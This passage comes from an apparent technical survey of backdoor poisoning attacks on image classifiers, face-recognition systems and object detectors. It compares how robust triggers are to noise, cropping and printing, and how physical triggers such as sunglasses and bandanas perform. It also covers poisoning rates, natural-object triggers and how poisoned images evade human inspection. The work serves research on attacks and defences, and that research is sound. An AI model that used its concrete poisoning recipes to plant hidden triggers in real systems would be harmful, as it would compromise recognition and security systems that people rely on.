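Noise with a variance of 1 turns a mid-grey pixel completely black or white 62% of the time, so little of the butterfly's colouring survives. Its outline survives because the mask stays the same. The noisy butterfly still worked on 87.6% of the deer images, so the network may have relied on the outline or on a patch of strong contrast. Testing a noisy patch of another shape would have helped to tell which.

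The rainbow shows the opposite pattern. Even light noise reduced its success by a third, while the first crop barely affected it. That makes sense if the network had learned the coloured bands, which noise disrupts but a crop leaves recognisable, since they look much the same all along the arc.

Cropping weakened the sunglasses and bullet-hole triggers most. Cropping sunglasses to their centre leaves only the bridge and the inner edges of the lenses, and cropping a scattered group of bullet holes to its centre may leave hardly any holes. The sunglasses figures are rough, since 86.7% is only about 13 test photographs and 26.7% is four.

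Xiang and colleagues conclude that most of the altered triggers still had high success rates, which is fair for mild damage. All nine triggers stayed above 60% with the lightest noise. But five of the nine fell below 50% after the heavier crop, so the features that matter often extend over much of the object.

Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, tried a wider range of changes on a published face-recognition network with a backdoor. The network distinguishes 2,622 people, and its trigger is a semi-transparent square with a pattern that the attackers computed from the network. The unaltered square succeeded on 89% of the test faces. Moving it out of place and covering part of it reduced the success rate most, and shrinking it reduced the rate far more than enlarging it. Sharpening or softening it had almost no effect, and higher contrast made it work better. Hiding the middle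 or the upper left of the square reduced success more than hiding the same number of pixels elsewhere. Changes too slight for a person to see never brought the success rate below one half.

This square was always in the same position during training, yet it worked better when Pasquini and Böhme moved it towards the centre of the picture. The attackers had designed it to excite neurons that the network already had, and those neurons may have tolerated shifts in position before any poisoning. The butterfly network, by contrast, had to learn its trigger from 150 nearly identical corners.

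The second network, which estimates a person's age, shows why success rates can mislead. Its backdoor makes it classify faces as "0–2 years", but even with the trigger completely covered, it put at least 40% of the faces in that class. The network was only about 55% accurate before the poisoning, and afterwards almost all its mistakes went to the target class. A 40% success rate for a badly damaged trigger may therefore mean that the trigger had no effect, so it has to be compared with the rate for images without a trigger.

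### Why earrings fail

Most of Xiang and colleagues' trigger objects lay beside the main subject and worked well, but in face recognition an object beside the face can be a poor trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed volunteers with seven different objects and retrained the last two layers of existing face-recognition networks on the pictures. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the objects succeeded at least 98% of the time on one network, VGG16. The seventh, clip-on earrings, succeeded 69% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 92%. Poisoning 40% of the data raised the earrings' success rate to about 80% but lowered clean accuracy to 75%.

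Two temporary tattoos worked as triggers even though they were about as small as the earrings, so size could not explain why the earrings failed. To see what the network was using, Wenger and colleagues drew class activation maps, which highlight the regions of an image that contribute most to the network's decision. The maps highlighted the face whether or not the person wore earrings.

They then moved the objects by digital editing and trained new networks for each position. An earring worked less well the further it was from the centre of the face. Sunglasses and a bandana moved down to the neck also lost much of their effect on VGG16:

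| Object | Success on the face (%) | Success off the face (%) | Clean accuracy, off the face (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99 | 69 | 91 |
| Bandana | 98 | 72 | 93 |
| Sunglasses | 99 | 81 | 90 |

Clean accuracy was 100% when the objects were on the face. An earring in the middle of a face was as good a trigger as sunglasses, so the problem was where the object was placed, not which object was used.

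The drop in clean accuracy suggests that the network learned to associate something in the faces themselves with the target label. If it made little use of the earring, it had no other way to fit the poisoned images. Wenger and colleagues found that it then tended to assign ordinary photographs to the target person as well. Some of the 69% is probably this kind of error and would have happened without the earring.

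On DenseNet, one of the other two networks, sunglasses worn at the neck succeeded 100% of the time, more often than on the face. But clean accuracy was only 82%, and it was 63% with earrings as the trigger. An attacker could hardly use such a network, because anyone who tested it would notice the errors. In general, then, off-face triggers either work badly or reduce the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

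This is partly because the networks' earlier layers came from networks trained to tell faces apart, a task for which anything beside the face is mostly irrelevant, and the poisoned data could change only the last two layers. Earrings might work better as triggers in a network trained from scratch. A classifier of animals or vehicles is also less likely to learn to ignore the edge of the picture, which is consistent with the success of the bug and the butterfly.

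### Other glasses, and triggers made to order

A backdoor can respond to a noisy or cropped trigger without responding to similar objects. Chen and colleagues found that glasses other than the trigger never set off their backdoors, even when they dropped their usual confidence threshold.

Wenger and colleagues got the same result at first. They tried 15 other pairs of sunglasses on networks with a sunglasses backdoor, and only one pair ever set it off. Then they noticed that three of their ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in the clean training photographs. When they trained new networks on only the other seven people, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor 100% of the time. The average rate at which 26 other accessories, such as scarves, masks and jewellery, set it off rose from 20% to more than 50%.

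The network learned to recognise one particular pair of sunglasses because the training data also included other people in glasses, labelled with their correct names. A broader rule, such as "anything dark around the eyes", would have got those photographs wrong. Without them, the broader rule added no training errors, so the poisoned images alone did not teach the network to recognise the specific pair. Chen and colleagues' much larger dataset very likely includes many people who wear glasses, which would explain their perfect result.

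When the trigger was a bandana, the clean data lacked correctly labelled examples of similar accessories, and more than half of the 26 accessories tested set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. Hats and headbands were among those that did so most often. An attacker can reduce these false alarms by adding such examples to the training data. When Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas, false alarms became much rarer, though they did not disappear. Nguyen and Tran use correctly labelled images with random warps for the same purpose with an invisible trigger.

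A network that ignores every other pair of glasses may still respond to something that looks nothing like glasses. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, looked for such patterns in poisoned networks, without using the original trigger or the training data. Ordinary adversarial examples were little help because they tend to look like meaningless static. The researchers therefore built a smoothed version of the classifier,

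$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left[f_\theta(D(x + \eta)) = c\right], \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $f_\theta$ stands for the predicted class. The smoothed classifier adds random noise $\eta$ to the image, removes it with a denoising network $D$, and returns the class that the original network would then choose most often. To fool $g$, an image has to change in ways that survive the noise, and such changes are often recognisable. In poisoned networks they included dense spots of colour, usually related to the colours of the trigger. A person picked out a suspicious spot, cut it out or made a plain square in its colour, and pasted the result onto other pictures.

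The original trigger, a small square of random colours, succeeded 72.6% of the time on a classifier with five ImageNet classes. The best of the new patches succeeded 89.2% of the time. It has some advantage because it was chosen from several, but patches cut at random from the same altered images succeeded only 11.0% of the time. With two classes, the original trigger succeeded 91.6% of the time, the new patch 98.8% and random patches 20.4%.

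Small patches can sometimes cause errors in networks without a backdoor too, so Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on such networks and found that the patches caused few errors. They also gave their tool to people who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors. Those people's patches worked 97% of the time on poisoned networks and 6% of the time on clean ones. The researchers applied the method only to backdoors with patch-like triggers, and they concede that their own experience may have helped them choose good patches.

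These findings are compatible with the wrong-glasses tests because the two groups chose what to test differently. Chen and colleagues tried a few objects, chosen without regard to the network, and none worked, whereas Sun and colleagues used the network to search an enormous number of possible patterns and found some that did. The clean training images also matter, because they may include many other glasses with correct labels but no bright square of the right colour.

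Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, offer a way to say which unfamiliar triggers will work. Let $h(x)$ again be the list of features that the network computes before its last layer. Images with the original trigger cluster around some point in the space of features, and at that point the target's score leads the next-best class by a margin $\gamma$. Suppose that a new trigger puts images within a distance $d$ of the same point, and that moving by one unit changes any class's score by at most $L$. The target's score can then fall by at most $Ld$ and a rival's can rise by at most $Ld$, so the target stays ahead if

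$$2Ld < \gamma.$$

The condition involves only features. Two triggers can look alike but be far apart in feature space, or look different but be close together. For example, two similar-looking pairs of sunglasses must be far apart in feature space if the network tells them apart.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues poisoned the training set with one faint computed pattern, then tested that pattern and others that were not in the training set. The original pattern succeeded 99.5% of the time. New patterns, which they optimised on their own separate network to produce similar features, succeeded 97.1% of the time. Random variations from the same restricted family succeeded 75.0% of the time, or 93.5% after the researchers discarded those whose features were too far from the original's. Patterns from outside the family succeeded 10.1% of the time, no better than guessing among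 ten classes.

The experiment used an original pattern designed to leave a large margin for other triggers, so it shows what is possible with a computed trigger, not how a butterfly or a pair of glasses would behave. But *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* gives a more general reason to expect alternative triggers. A network compresses an image's pixels into far fewer features, so many different changes to the pixels can shift the features in the same direction.

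### Spill-over to other classes

If an attacker adds a bug only to pictures of cats and labels them "dog", the network may also classify frogs with the bug as dogs. This "collateral damage" has the same cause as the false alarms with sunglasses. The poisoned images fit both the rule "a bug means dog" and the rule "a cat with a bug means dog", and no training picture shows a frog with a bug and the label "frog" to rule out the first.

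The evidence from Xiang and colleagues' own attacks is indirect. They used a detector that searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign images from all other classes to the target class. It succeeded in two of the nine cases, the butterfly and the tennis ball, even though each attack had used a single source class. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to spill-over. Spill-over evidently varies a good deal between attacks.

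Truong and colleagues compared poisoning a single source class with spreading the same number of poisoned images over all classes except the target. Spreading them worked better in every combination of network and dataset they tested. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 58% for one source class and 97% for many. With NasNet, another standard design, the rates were 27% and 73%.

The results suggest that a network learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of image and always leads to the same label. This is expected from the argument about position, because the network can entangle a trigger that appears only on trucks with features of trucks. The test images came from outside the target class. If they included classes that never carried the trigger in training, the lower figures would also reflect that the trigger's effect did not fully carry over to those classes.

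An attacker who wants to prevent spill-over could add the missing counterexamples, such as frog images that contain a bug and are labeled "frog". This requires altering more images, which gives an inspector more bugs to notice.

### Further training on clean images

A developer may take a network trained on public data and continue training it on a smaller private collection. Truong and colleagues imitated this with a clean set a quarter the size of the poisoned one. The table gives the percentage success rate of the black square in its fixed position.

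| Network | Flowers, before | Flowers, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 8 | 74 | 4 |
| NasNet | 65 | 18 | 74 | 9 |
| NasNet-Mobile | 33 | 5 | 67 | 5 |

A few passes through the clean data were enough, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. Most of the remaining rates are close to what ordinary mistakes would produce, but NasNet's 18% on flowers is an exception. Some whole-image patterns also survived when they were strong enough to be plainly visible.

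A backdoor can fade when the network is retrained on clean images, even though images without the trigger don't contradict it. This is probably because they don't reinforce it either, so weights that served only the backdoor drift as the network adjusts to the new images. Liao and colleagues' backdoor similarly faded once they stopped supplying poisoned data. How much a backdoor fades must depend on how much the retraining changes the network. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign backdoor still did considerable damage after they adapted the network to Swedish signs.

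When the trigger is an everyday object, the clean photographs used for retraining may also contain it. If they include people in sunglasses labelled with their own names, those examples directly contradict a sunglasses backdoor, so retraining should weaken it faster than a backdoor triggered by a pattern that never occurs in clean photographs. However, retraining is unlikely to erase the network's features for sunglasses, because the network needs them to recognise those people.

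Developers who know the trigger can also train the network to ignore it, but this may not remove the whole backdoor. According to *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, such unlearning moves images with the known trigger back towards the clean ones in feature space but can leave the target region in place, so that alternative triggers still reach it. Feng and colleagues found that defences which reshape the network's features suppressed their unseen triggers better than defences which only clean the input image, but often reduced clean accuracy more.

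## Real objects in front of a camera

An attacker who uses a real object as the trigger never has to touch an image file, but gives up control over the pixels in exchange. Pasted glasses have the same values in every picture, but real ones look different whenever the wearer turns or the light changes. The mask formula can be adapted to show this:

$$\tilde{x} = c\big(x \odot (1-m_s) + v_s \odot m_s\big).$$

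Here $s$ represents the conditions of the photograph, such as the angle, distance and light. They determine which pixels the object covers, $m_s$, and how it looks, $v_s$. The function $c$ represents later changes to the picture, including blur, sensor noise and compression. This is still a simplification, because a real object also casts shadows on its surroundings. The backdoor has to work for values of $s$ that the attacker can't fully control and that the training images may not have covered.

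Distance affects some systems more than others. An object of width $W$ at distance $d$ appears about $kW/d$ pixels wide, where $k$ depends on the camera, so at twice the distance it covers a quarter of the pixels. Face-recognition software usually crops the image to the face and scales it to a fixed size, so glasses take up about the same share of the picture at any distance, though a faraway face has less detail. A system that processes an image of a whole room doesn't correct for distance in this way.

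### Five friends and two pairs of glasses

Gu and colleagues photographed one stop sign with a Post-it on it. Chen and colleagues ran a larger test in the same year. They photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses. This gave them 50 photographs with no digital editing.

The researchers found that poisoning with faintly blended glasses worked on real glasses only if the training set also contained photographs of people wearing them. So they tested each friend in turn. They added the 20 photographs of the other four friends wearing the same pair to the training set with the target's label, along with up to 180 faces from the original collection into which they had blended a picture of the glasses at a ratio of 0.2. They then tested the model on the five photographs of the remaining friend, whose face was not in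 the training data.

The results depended heavily on who wore the glasses. With the sunglasses, two of the five friends reached a success rate of 100% with 40 poisoned images, half of them real photographs and half edited. The other three stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses were less effective, as they had been in the purely digital tests, but with 80 poisoned images all five reached at least 20%.

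Each person was photographed five times, so a 20% success rate means the attack worked in one photograph. Chen and colleagues infer that the attack works from at least one angle for every wearer, and they consider this a severe threat. An attacker at a door can turn their head and try again, unless the system locks them out or a guard is watching. A perfect score doesn't establish that the glasses always work, because glasses that work in 75% of photographs have a 24% chance of succeeding in all five.

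Some photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses, and a few of these also triggered the backdoor. The training set probably helped these photographs trigger it, since it included photographs of the other four friends, also taken from five angles.

Pasting opaque glasses into the edited images worked better than blending them in faintly, and 20 to 40 poisoned images could be enough. The attack worked about as well on VGG-Face as on DeepID. For one friend in reading glasses, it reached 100% success on VGG-Face with just the 20 real photographs, but fell short of that on DeepID with 200 poisoned images. This may be partly because DeepID's much smaller pictures leave very few pixels for a thin frame.

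Chen and colleagues also repeated their single-photograph attack with each of the 50 pictures, and it worked every time. This is a weaker test of a physical attack because the trigger was one particular image file, and someone who came back to the camera the next day would produce a different photograph.

### Seven objects and ten volunteers

Wenger and colleagues built a much larger collection for their study of physical triggers. They photographed ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors and against various backgrounds. Of the 3,205 pictures, 535 show a volunteer without a trigger and 2,670 show a volunteer wearing one: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, one of two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. The volunteers wore the objects in both the training and test photographs, so there was no editing at either stage.

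The table gives results in per cent at a poisoning rate of 25%, averaged over runs with each of the ten people as the target. It leaves out the earrings, which worked poorly as triggers because they lie outside the part of the picture these networks rely on.

| Object | VGG16, success | VGG16, clean accuracy | ResNet50, success | ResNet50, clean accuracy | DenseNet, success | DenseNet, clean accuracy |
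|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 100 | 98 | 98 | 90 | 96 | 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 99 |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 95 | 92 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 95 | 93 |
| White tape | 98 | 98 | 95 | 97 | 81 | 94 |
| Bandana | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 94 |

Six of the seven objects had success rates above 90% on VGG16 and ResNet50, and five did on DenseNet. Networks without a backdoor put about 10% of the same pictures in the target class, as expected because one wearer in ten is the target, so ordinary mistakes explain hardly any of this success.

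The triggers had a negligible effect on clean accuracy in VGG16, but on the other two networks the dots and tattoos lowered it from 99 or 100% to between 90 and 93%. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect as negligible, but a customer who expected near-perfect recognition of ten people would probably notice this drop. Only the sunglasses combined a high success rate with almost unchanged accuracy on all three networks.

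### What 25% means here

The paper concludes that an attacker has to poison 15 to 25% of the training data. That sounds far more demanding than the 57 images in 600,000 that Chen and colleagues needed for their pasted glasses, but the percentage is high mainly because the training set was so small. Wenger and colleagues trained on 80% of their 535 clean photographs, or 428. To make up a quarter of the total, the attacker adds a third as many poisoned ones:

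$$n_p = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\, n_c = \frac{0.25}{0.75} \times 428 \approx 143.$$

At 15%, the number is about 76. These numbers are ordinary for a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues used 150 pictures of cats with a bug, or 0.3% of CIFAR-10. Someone attacking a dataset of 600,000 faces would not necessarily need 200,000 photographs of people in bandanas.

A set of 143 poisoned photographs may not always be enough. Each volunteer had about 43 clean training photographs, so roughly three quarters of the pictures labelled as the target were poisoned. The networks could also tell faces apart before the experiment began, and with so few clean pictures to fit, they could easily learn an additional rule.

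The test was also easier than Chen and colleagues' because the same ten people wore the objects in training and in the test. The network had probably been trained on each wearer's face with the trigger and the target's label, so part of what it learned may have been specific to those faces. This could help explain why the success rates varied so little, while Chen and colleagues' results for unfamiliar faces ranged from one photograph in five to all five.

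Two further experiments used more classes. In the first, Wenger and colleagues mixed their ten volunteers with 65 public figures from PubFig, imitating a crowdworker who supplies only part of a dataset. They poisoned a quarter of the attacker's own pictures and used a public figure as the target. The sunglasses succeeded 100% of the time, the filled-in tattoo 99%, the bandana 98% and the outlined tattoo 97%. The dots fell to 85%, with large differences between targets, and the white tape to 68%. In the second, which used up to 500 classes, the sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%. Large, distinctive objects therefore seem to remain effective as the number of classes grows, while small, plain ones lose some of their effect.

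The researchers also blurred, compressed and added noise to the test photographs, without changing the networks. With the sunglasses and the bandana, the attack often still worked when the images were degraded enough to noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary faces. With some of the smaller objects, the attack's success rate fell along with accuracy. In a small video trial, the researchers filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new place and extracted the faces with standard software. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

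Faces are an unusually favourable case because every picture has the same layout. Wenger and colleagues tried one other task, with nine kinds of object such as backpacks, mugs and running shoes, and a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger. The attack's success rate and the accuracy on clean pictures both levelled off at around 90% once more than about 5 to 10% of the training data was poisoned. However, the clean pictures came from ImageNet, and the researchers photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings. The network could therefore have learned to recognise the setting or the camera instead of the sticker. Photographs of the same objects in the same places without stickers would have shown whether it had.

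### Edited pictures as stand-ins for real objects

Editing a bandana into existing photographs is much easier than finding willing subjects and taking hundreds of photographs of them wearing one. An attacker could train the backdoor on the edited photographs and wear a real bandana later. Wenger and colleagues tested this with the bandana and the sunglasses. They photographed each object against a blank background, cut it out and laid it over clean portraits. They poisoned networks with the edited portraits alone, at rates of up to 40%, and tested them on both edited pictures and real photographs. The real objects set off the backdoor about as often as the edited ones.

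Chen and colleagues had found that they needed to include some real photographs. Differences in experimental conditions could explain at least part of the contrast with Wenger and colleagues' result. Chen and colleagues reported the problem for glasses blended in at a ratio of 0.2, so the network had to recognise a solid object seen from the side after training on a faint, flat picture of it. Wenger and colleagues pasted opaque cut-outs, poisoned a far larger share of the data, and tested on the same people whose portraits they had edited. Edited pictures can evidently replace real ones under favourable conditions, but it is less clear from these two studies whether they can do so in a large dataset for someone whose portraits were not edited.

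### Printing the picture and photographing it

Another way to put a trigger in front of a camera is to print the altered picture. The trigger then has to survive the printer, the lighting and the lens. Wang and colleagues used this method to compare eight older attacks with their VSSC triggers, which are objects that an image editor generates separately for each picture. They printed the test images, photographed them with a phone in natural light from 30 to 40 centimetres away, and gave the photographs to the classifier.

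The table shows five of the attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on pictures of 15 dog breeds, with a poisoning rate of 5%. The BadNets trigger is a small black-and-white grid, and Blended mixes in a picture of Hello Kitty at a ratio of 0.1. SSBA uses a neural network to hide a string of text in each image, which leaves a faint pattern that differs between images. WaNet warps the image, and the VSSC trigger is a red flower. The counts and intervals are calculated from the published percentages.

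| Attack | Success on image files (%) | Success on photographed prints (%) | Count out of 42 | 95% interval (%) | Clean accuracy on prints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.57 | 0.00 | 0 | 0–8 | 88.10 |
| Blended | 97.29 | 26.19 | 11 | 15–41 | 83.33 |
| SSBA | 99.43 | 0.00 | 0 | 0–8 | 80.95 |
| WaNet | 99.57 | 76.19 | 32 | 61–87 | 33.33 |
| VSSC | 95.65 | 97.62 | 41 | 88–100 | 92.86 |

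Every figure for the prints is a multiple of 1/42, so there were probably 42 pictures, three from each of the 14 breeds other than the target. One picture changes a rate by 2.4 points, so two decimal places overstate the test's precision. VSSC's slightly higher success on prints than on files is too small to be meaningful, as is its lead of two pictures over BadNets in clean accuracy. But the gap between 41 successes and 11, or none, is much too large to be chance. A second test, on what appear to be 30 pictures of food, gave VSSC 93.33%, Blended 33.33%, and BadNets and SSBA 6.67% each.

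WaNet's 76.19% success rate is weak evidence that an invisible trigger can survive printing, because the network classified only 14 of the 42 clean prints correctly. A network that tends to put any photographed print in the target class would have a high success rate even if the trigger had no effect. Other runs also suggest this explanation. On the food pictures with 10% poisoning, WaNet's success rate was 96.67%, while accuracy on clean prints was 3.33%, or one picture in 30. On a different network, VGG19, clean accuracy on the dog prints was 73.81%, and WaNet succeeded only 11.90% of the time.

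The failure of BadNets is more surprising because a printed grid is still plainly visible to a person. Visibility alone therefore doesn't make a trigger robust. Wang and colleagues argue that the older networks had learned the exact appearance of their triggers, which printing changes, whereas the network trained on many different flowers had learned something more general. In their heat maps, the regions that influenced the prediction moved away from the grid after distortion but stayed on the flower.

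The comparison doesn't show how well a determined attacker could do with the older methods, for example by including photographed prints in the training set or using a stronger trigger in the test than in training. Blended used a blend ratio of 0.1 in both training and testing, although its inventors recommended a higher ratio at test time. Even so, it worked on 20 of the 42 dog prints with VGG19, compared with 38 for VSSC.

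Wang and colleagues also damaged the image files directly. Compression and noise disabled almost all the invisible triggers, and strong blurring stopped some of the visible ones. VSSC held up best overall because its flower trigger can be large without looking out of place, so more of it remains after the damage.

### From a generated flower to a real one

A photographed print still shows a generated flower. For a harder test, Wang and colleagues collected 100 photographs of each of four real objects, beside dogs or with food. They took more than 70% of the pictures themselves and found the rest on social media. The trigger objects in the training set were all generated. The table gives success rates in per cent for ResNet-18.

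| Object | 5% poisoned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flower (dogs) | 65 | 79 | 83 | 89 |
| Harness (dogs) | 61 | 70 | 79 | 83 |
| Nuts (food) | 60 | 71 | 80 | 81 |
| Strawberry (food) | 62 | 69 | 72 | 83 |

With VGG19, the rates at 5% ranged from 59% to 68%. With 100 photographs, a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the data don't show that any of these objects is better than the others.

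The results for the red flower help separate the effect of the camera from that of the object. At 5% poisoning, the flower worked on 96% of edited files and 98% of photographed prints, but only 65% of photographs of real flowers. Printing and photographing the images did not measurably weaken the attack, but success fell by about 30 points when real flowers in different scenes replaced the generated ones. The editor's flowers probably resemble each other in size, style and position more than real flowers do, and the network learned what they had in common. The harness may face a further obstacle, since real dogs often wear one and correctly labelled photographs of them would contradict the backdoor.

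Poisoning more of the training data closed much of the gap, but it required mislabeling many pictures. The dog dataset has 1,300 training images per breed and 19,500 in all. Poisoning 5% means giving 975 pictures of other breeds the target label, "Maltese dog", so that they make up 43% of all the pictures with that label. At 30% they make up 82%, so anyone who looked through the pictures labeled "Maltese dog" would see mostly other breeds.

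### Faces the network was not trained on

Many face-recognition systems must handle people who were not in the training set, which researchers call open-set recognition. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software checks whether two lists are close enough to belong to the same person. This lets a company enrol a new employee without retraining the network. A backdoor in such a system makes anyone with the trigger match the target person.

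Wang and colleagues tested this by poisoning 1% of a collection of about 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people. In separate attacks, they added generated green glasses and generated bandanas to the faces. For comparison, they pasted on a photograph of the same green glasses, and in a further attack they added a chessboard patch to the cheek. They then photographed volunteers wearing real green glasses, a real bandana or a printed chessboard.

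| Trigger in training | Success on edited files (%) | Success with the real object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Green glasses, generated | 91.07 | 80.52 |
| Green glasses, pasted | 91.30 | 63.31 |
| Bandana, generated | 98.98 | 91.64 |
| Chessboard patch, pasted | 84.79 | 68.78 |

The two rows for green glasses are the most useful to compare, since both attacks worked equally well on files and the volunteers wore real glasses in both tests. The network trained on generated glasses did 17 points better. The generator redraws the glasses for each face, while pasting repeats one picture, so this result supports the idea that varied training images help a backdoor work on camera. The chessboard's 69% also shows that a simple patch can work as a physical object, even though the grid failed completely on the dog prints.

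The absolute rates should be read with some caution. The real-object test combined 50 photographs with a trigger and 50 without into many pairs, which are not independent of one another. Two of the invisible attacks, including WaNet, scored 49% on files and about 48% on photographed prints, so a rate near 50% may be what this measure gives when a trigger has little effect. If so, the pasted glasses, at 63%, were only slightly effective.

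Wang and colleagues have no real-object results for the invisible triggers, because nothing a person could wear would slightly warp the whole picture. *DETOUR* adds that faint patterns are a poor choice even when someone can print them, since changes in lighting and the properties of the printed material easily obscure them.

### Relabelling photographs that already exist

Every approach described so far requires someone to photograph, paste or generate the trigger. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (from the same research group as the study of ten volunteers) instead uses objects that already appear together in public collections. For example, if many photographs show a pencil on a desk, an attacker can relabel those photographs "chair" and leave the labels on photographs of desks without pencils unchanged, so that the pencil acts as the trigger.

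The difficulty is finding an object that appears often enough with enough different classes. The researchers used ImageNet and Open Images, which has about 1.7 million photographs. They needed a list of every object visible in each picture. Open Images provides these lists, but for ImageNet they used lists produced by another network. When they checked 20 of the ImageNet pictures by hand, they found 14 objects wrongly listed and 16 missing.

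Let $y_{ki}$ be 1 if photograph $k$ contains object $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The number of photographs that contain both $i$ and $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k y_{ki}\, y_{kj}.$$

The researchers turned these counts into a graph, a network of points and lines. Each point is a kind of object, and a line joins two points if the objects appear together in at least 15 photographs. A good trigger is a point with many strong connections. They tried several ways of measuring this, of which the most consistent was betweenness centrality:

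$$b_i = \sum_{j \neq i \neq k} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}},$$

where $\sigma_{jk}$ is the number of shortest paths from $j$ to $k$ and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through $i$. An object that turns up in many otherwise unrelated scenes gets a high score.

The researchers next chose the classes to poison from among the trigger's neighbours. If two of these classes often appear together, a picture of one may also show the other, which interferes with training. They therefore looked for the largest group of neighbours with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. Finding the largest one exactly is impractical for big graphs, so they ran a quick approximate method several times and kept the best result. They also required every class to have at least 200 photographs without the trigger and 50 with it.

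The triggers found include wheels, chairs and jeans in Open Images, and jeans, doormats and chain-link fences in ImageNet. Jeans, for example, can be used to poison the guitar, motorcycle, umbrella and skateboard classes. The table gives average results, as percentages, for three triggers from each collection. Most tests used ten classes and poisoned a fifth of the training data.

| Collection and method | Clean accuracy | Success rate |
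|---|---|---|
| Open Images, no backdoor | 79 | 0 |
| Open Images, without the independent set | 58 | 63 |
| Open Images, full method | 72 | 68 |
| ImageNet, no backdoor | 81 | 0 |
| ImageNet, without the independent set | 59 | 71 |
| ImageNet, full method | 70 | 58 |

The independent set improved both measures in Open Images. In ImageNet it raised clean accuracy by 11 points but lowered attack success by 13 points, so whether it helps there depends on which of the two the attacker values more.

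These success rates are well below those for sunglasses and bandanas. The objects vary more, and they may be small, partly hidden or far from the main subject. The method also assumes that different examples of an object look reasonably alike, which is more plausible for jeans than for chairs. Clean accuracy fell by 7 and 11 points, enough for a validation test to reveal a problem. Adding ten unpoisoned classes to the jeans datasets left the success rate at 63% in Open Images and 58% in ImageNet.

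An attacker who used jeans as a trigger would also risk setting off the backdoor by accident. The researchers excluded eyes, hands and people for this reason, but photographs of a motorcycle beside someone in jeans are fairly common. A classifier that got them wrong would soon arouse suspicion. The method is more convincing for its stated purpose of giving researchers realistic data for testing defences without having to photograph thousands of volunteers.

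### Triggers anywhere in the room

An object detector has to handle objects at all distances and positions. Wang and colleagues trained one with generated lemons and beach balls as triggers, then tested it with real ones. The attack meant to make every object disappear from the detector's output succeeded for 97 to 99% of objects. Making the detector label everything an aeroplane was harder, with success rates of 70 to 80%. The researchers explain that hiding an object only requires the detector to treat it as background, while relabelling it requires the detector to locate it correctly and then give it the wrong class.

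Measurements in *DETOUR* (2026) show that a trigger trained at one position and size can fail badly when either changes. A 50-by-50-pixel patch that always sat in the same place during training made the detector mislabel objects 85% of the time when it appeared there again, but only 4.5% of the time on average across a grid of positions covering the whole picture. In a related test, a patch trained at 50 pixels worked 87% of the time at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. A real object that moved far enough from the camera to shrink this much would rarely work as a trigger, even while still in the picture.

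To solve this, *DETOUR* uses training images that show the mug at many angles, sizes and positions, so they cover many values of $s$ in the formula at the start of this section instead of one. It limits the range of sizes because a very small mug gets lost in the detector's early layers and a very large one interferes with the recognition of everything else.

This variety takes a lot of poisoned data. The mug appears in 30% of the training images when the attacker wants the detector to misclassify objects, and in 70% when the attacker wants it to miss them entirely. The attacker in *DETOUR* can poison this many images because they train the detector themselves and then publish it for others to download. Someone who could only contribute pictures to a shared dataset would be able to poison far fewer. The inserted views also vary only in angle, size and position, so they don't prepare the detector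 for a mug in dim light or half hidden behind a laptop.

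## Whether people notice the trigger

A trigger that works on camera is of little use to an attacker if someone removes the poisoned images before training. A person who looks through a dataset might notice that someone has changed the pixels, that an object looks out of place, or that the label is wrong. These signs are largely independent. For example, an unedited photograph of a man in sunglasses contains no odd object, but it can still be labeled with another man's name. The table shows which signs some common triggers leave in the training images.

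| Trigger | Altered pixels | Odd object | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch of noise | Obvious | Yes | Usually |
| Pasted sunglasses | Perhaps at the edges | No, if they sit on the eyes | Usually |
| Real sunglasses, photographed | None | No | Usually |
| Flower added by an image editor | Sometimes, as flaws in the picture | Depends on the scene | Usually |
| Slight warp | Hard to see | No | Usually |
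| Invisible clean-label change | Hard to see | No | No |

### Without an original to compare

Wang and colleagues point out that nobody compares poisoned images with the originals during a real attack. An inspector normally has only the poisoned image. Norms and PSNR are computed from the difference between the two, so a visible object scores as a very conspicuous trigger. Adding a flower beside a dog changes the picture a great deal by these measures, but a viewer who has only the poisoned image has no reason to think the flower was added.

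Some user studies do show people the original image. *Megatron* (2024), which presents a clean-label attack with an invisible trigger, describes a study in which volunteers saw each clean image next to its poisoned version. On a similarity scale from 1 to 5, more than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9. The volunteers then had to pick the malicious image in each pair, and for about half of the images fewer than 48% chose correctly, which is close to guessing. That figure is a median, so the other half may include images that people recognised easily. The same test would not be useful for a visible trigger such as sunglasses, because anyone could see which face had them added.

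### What the user studies asked

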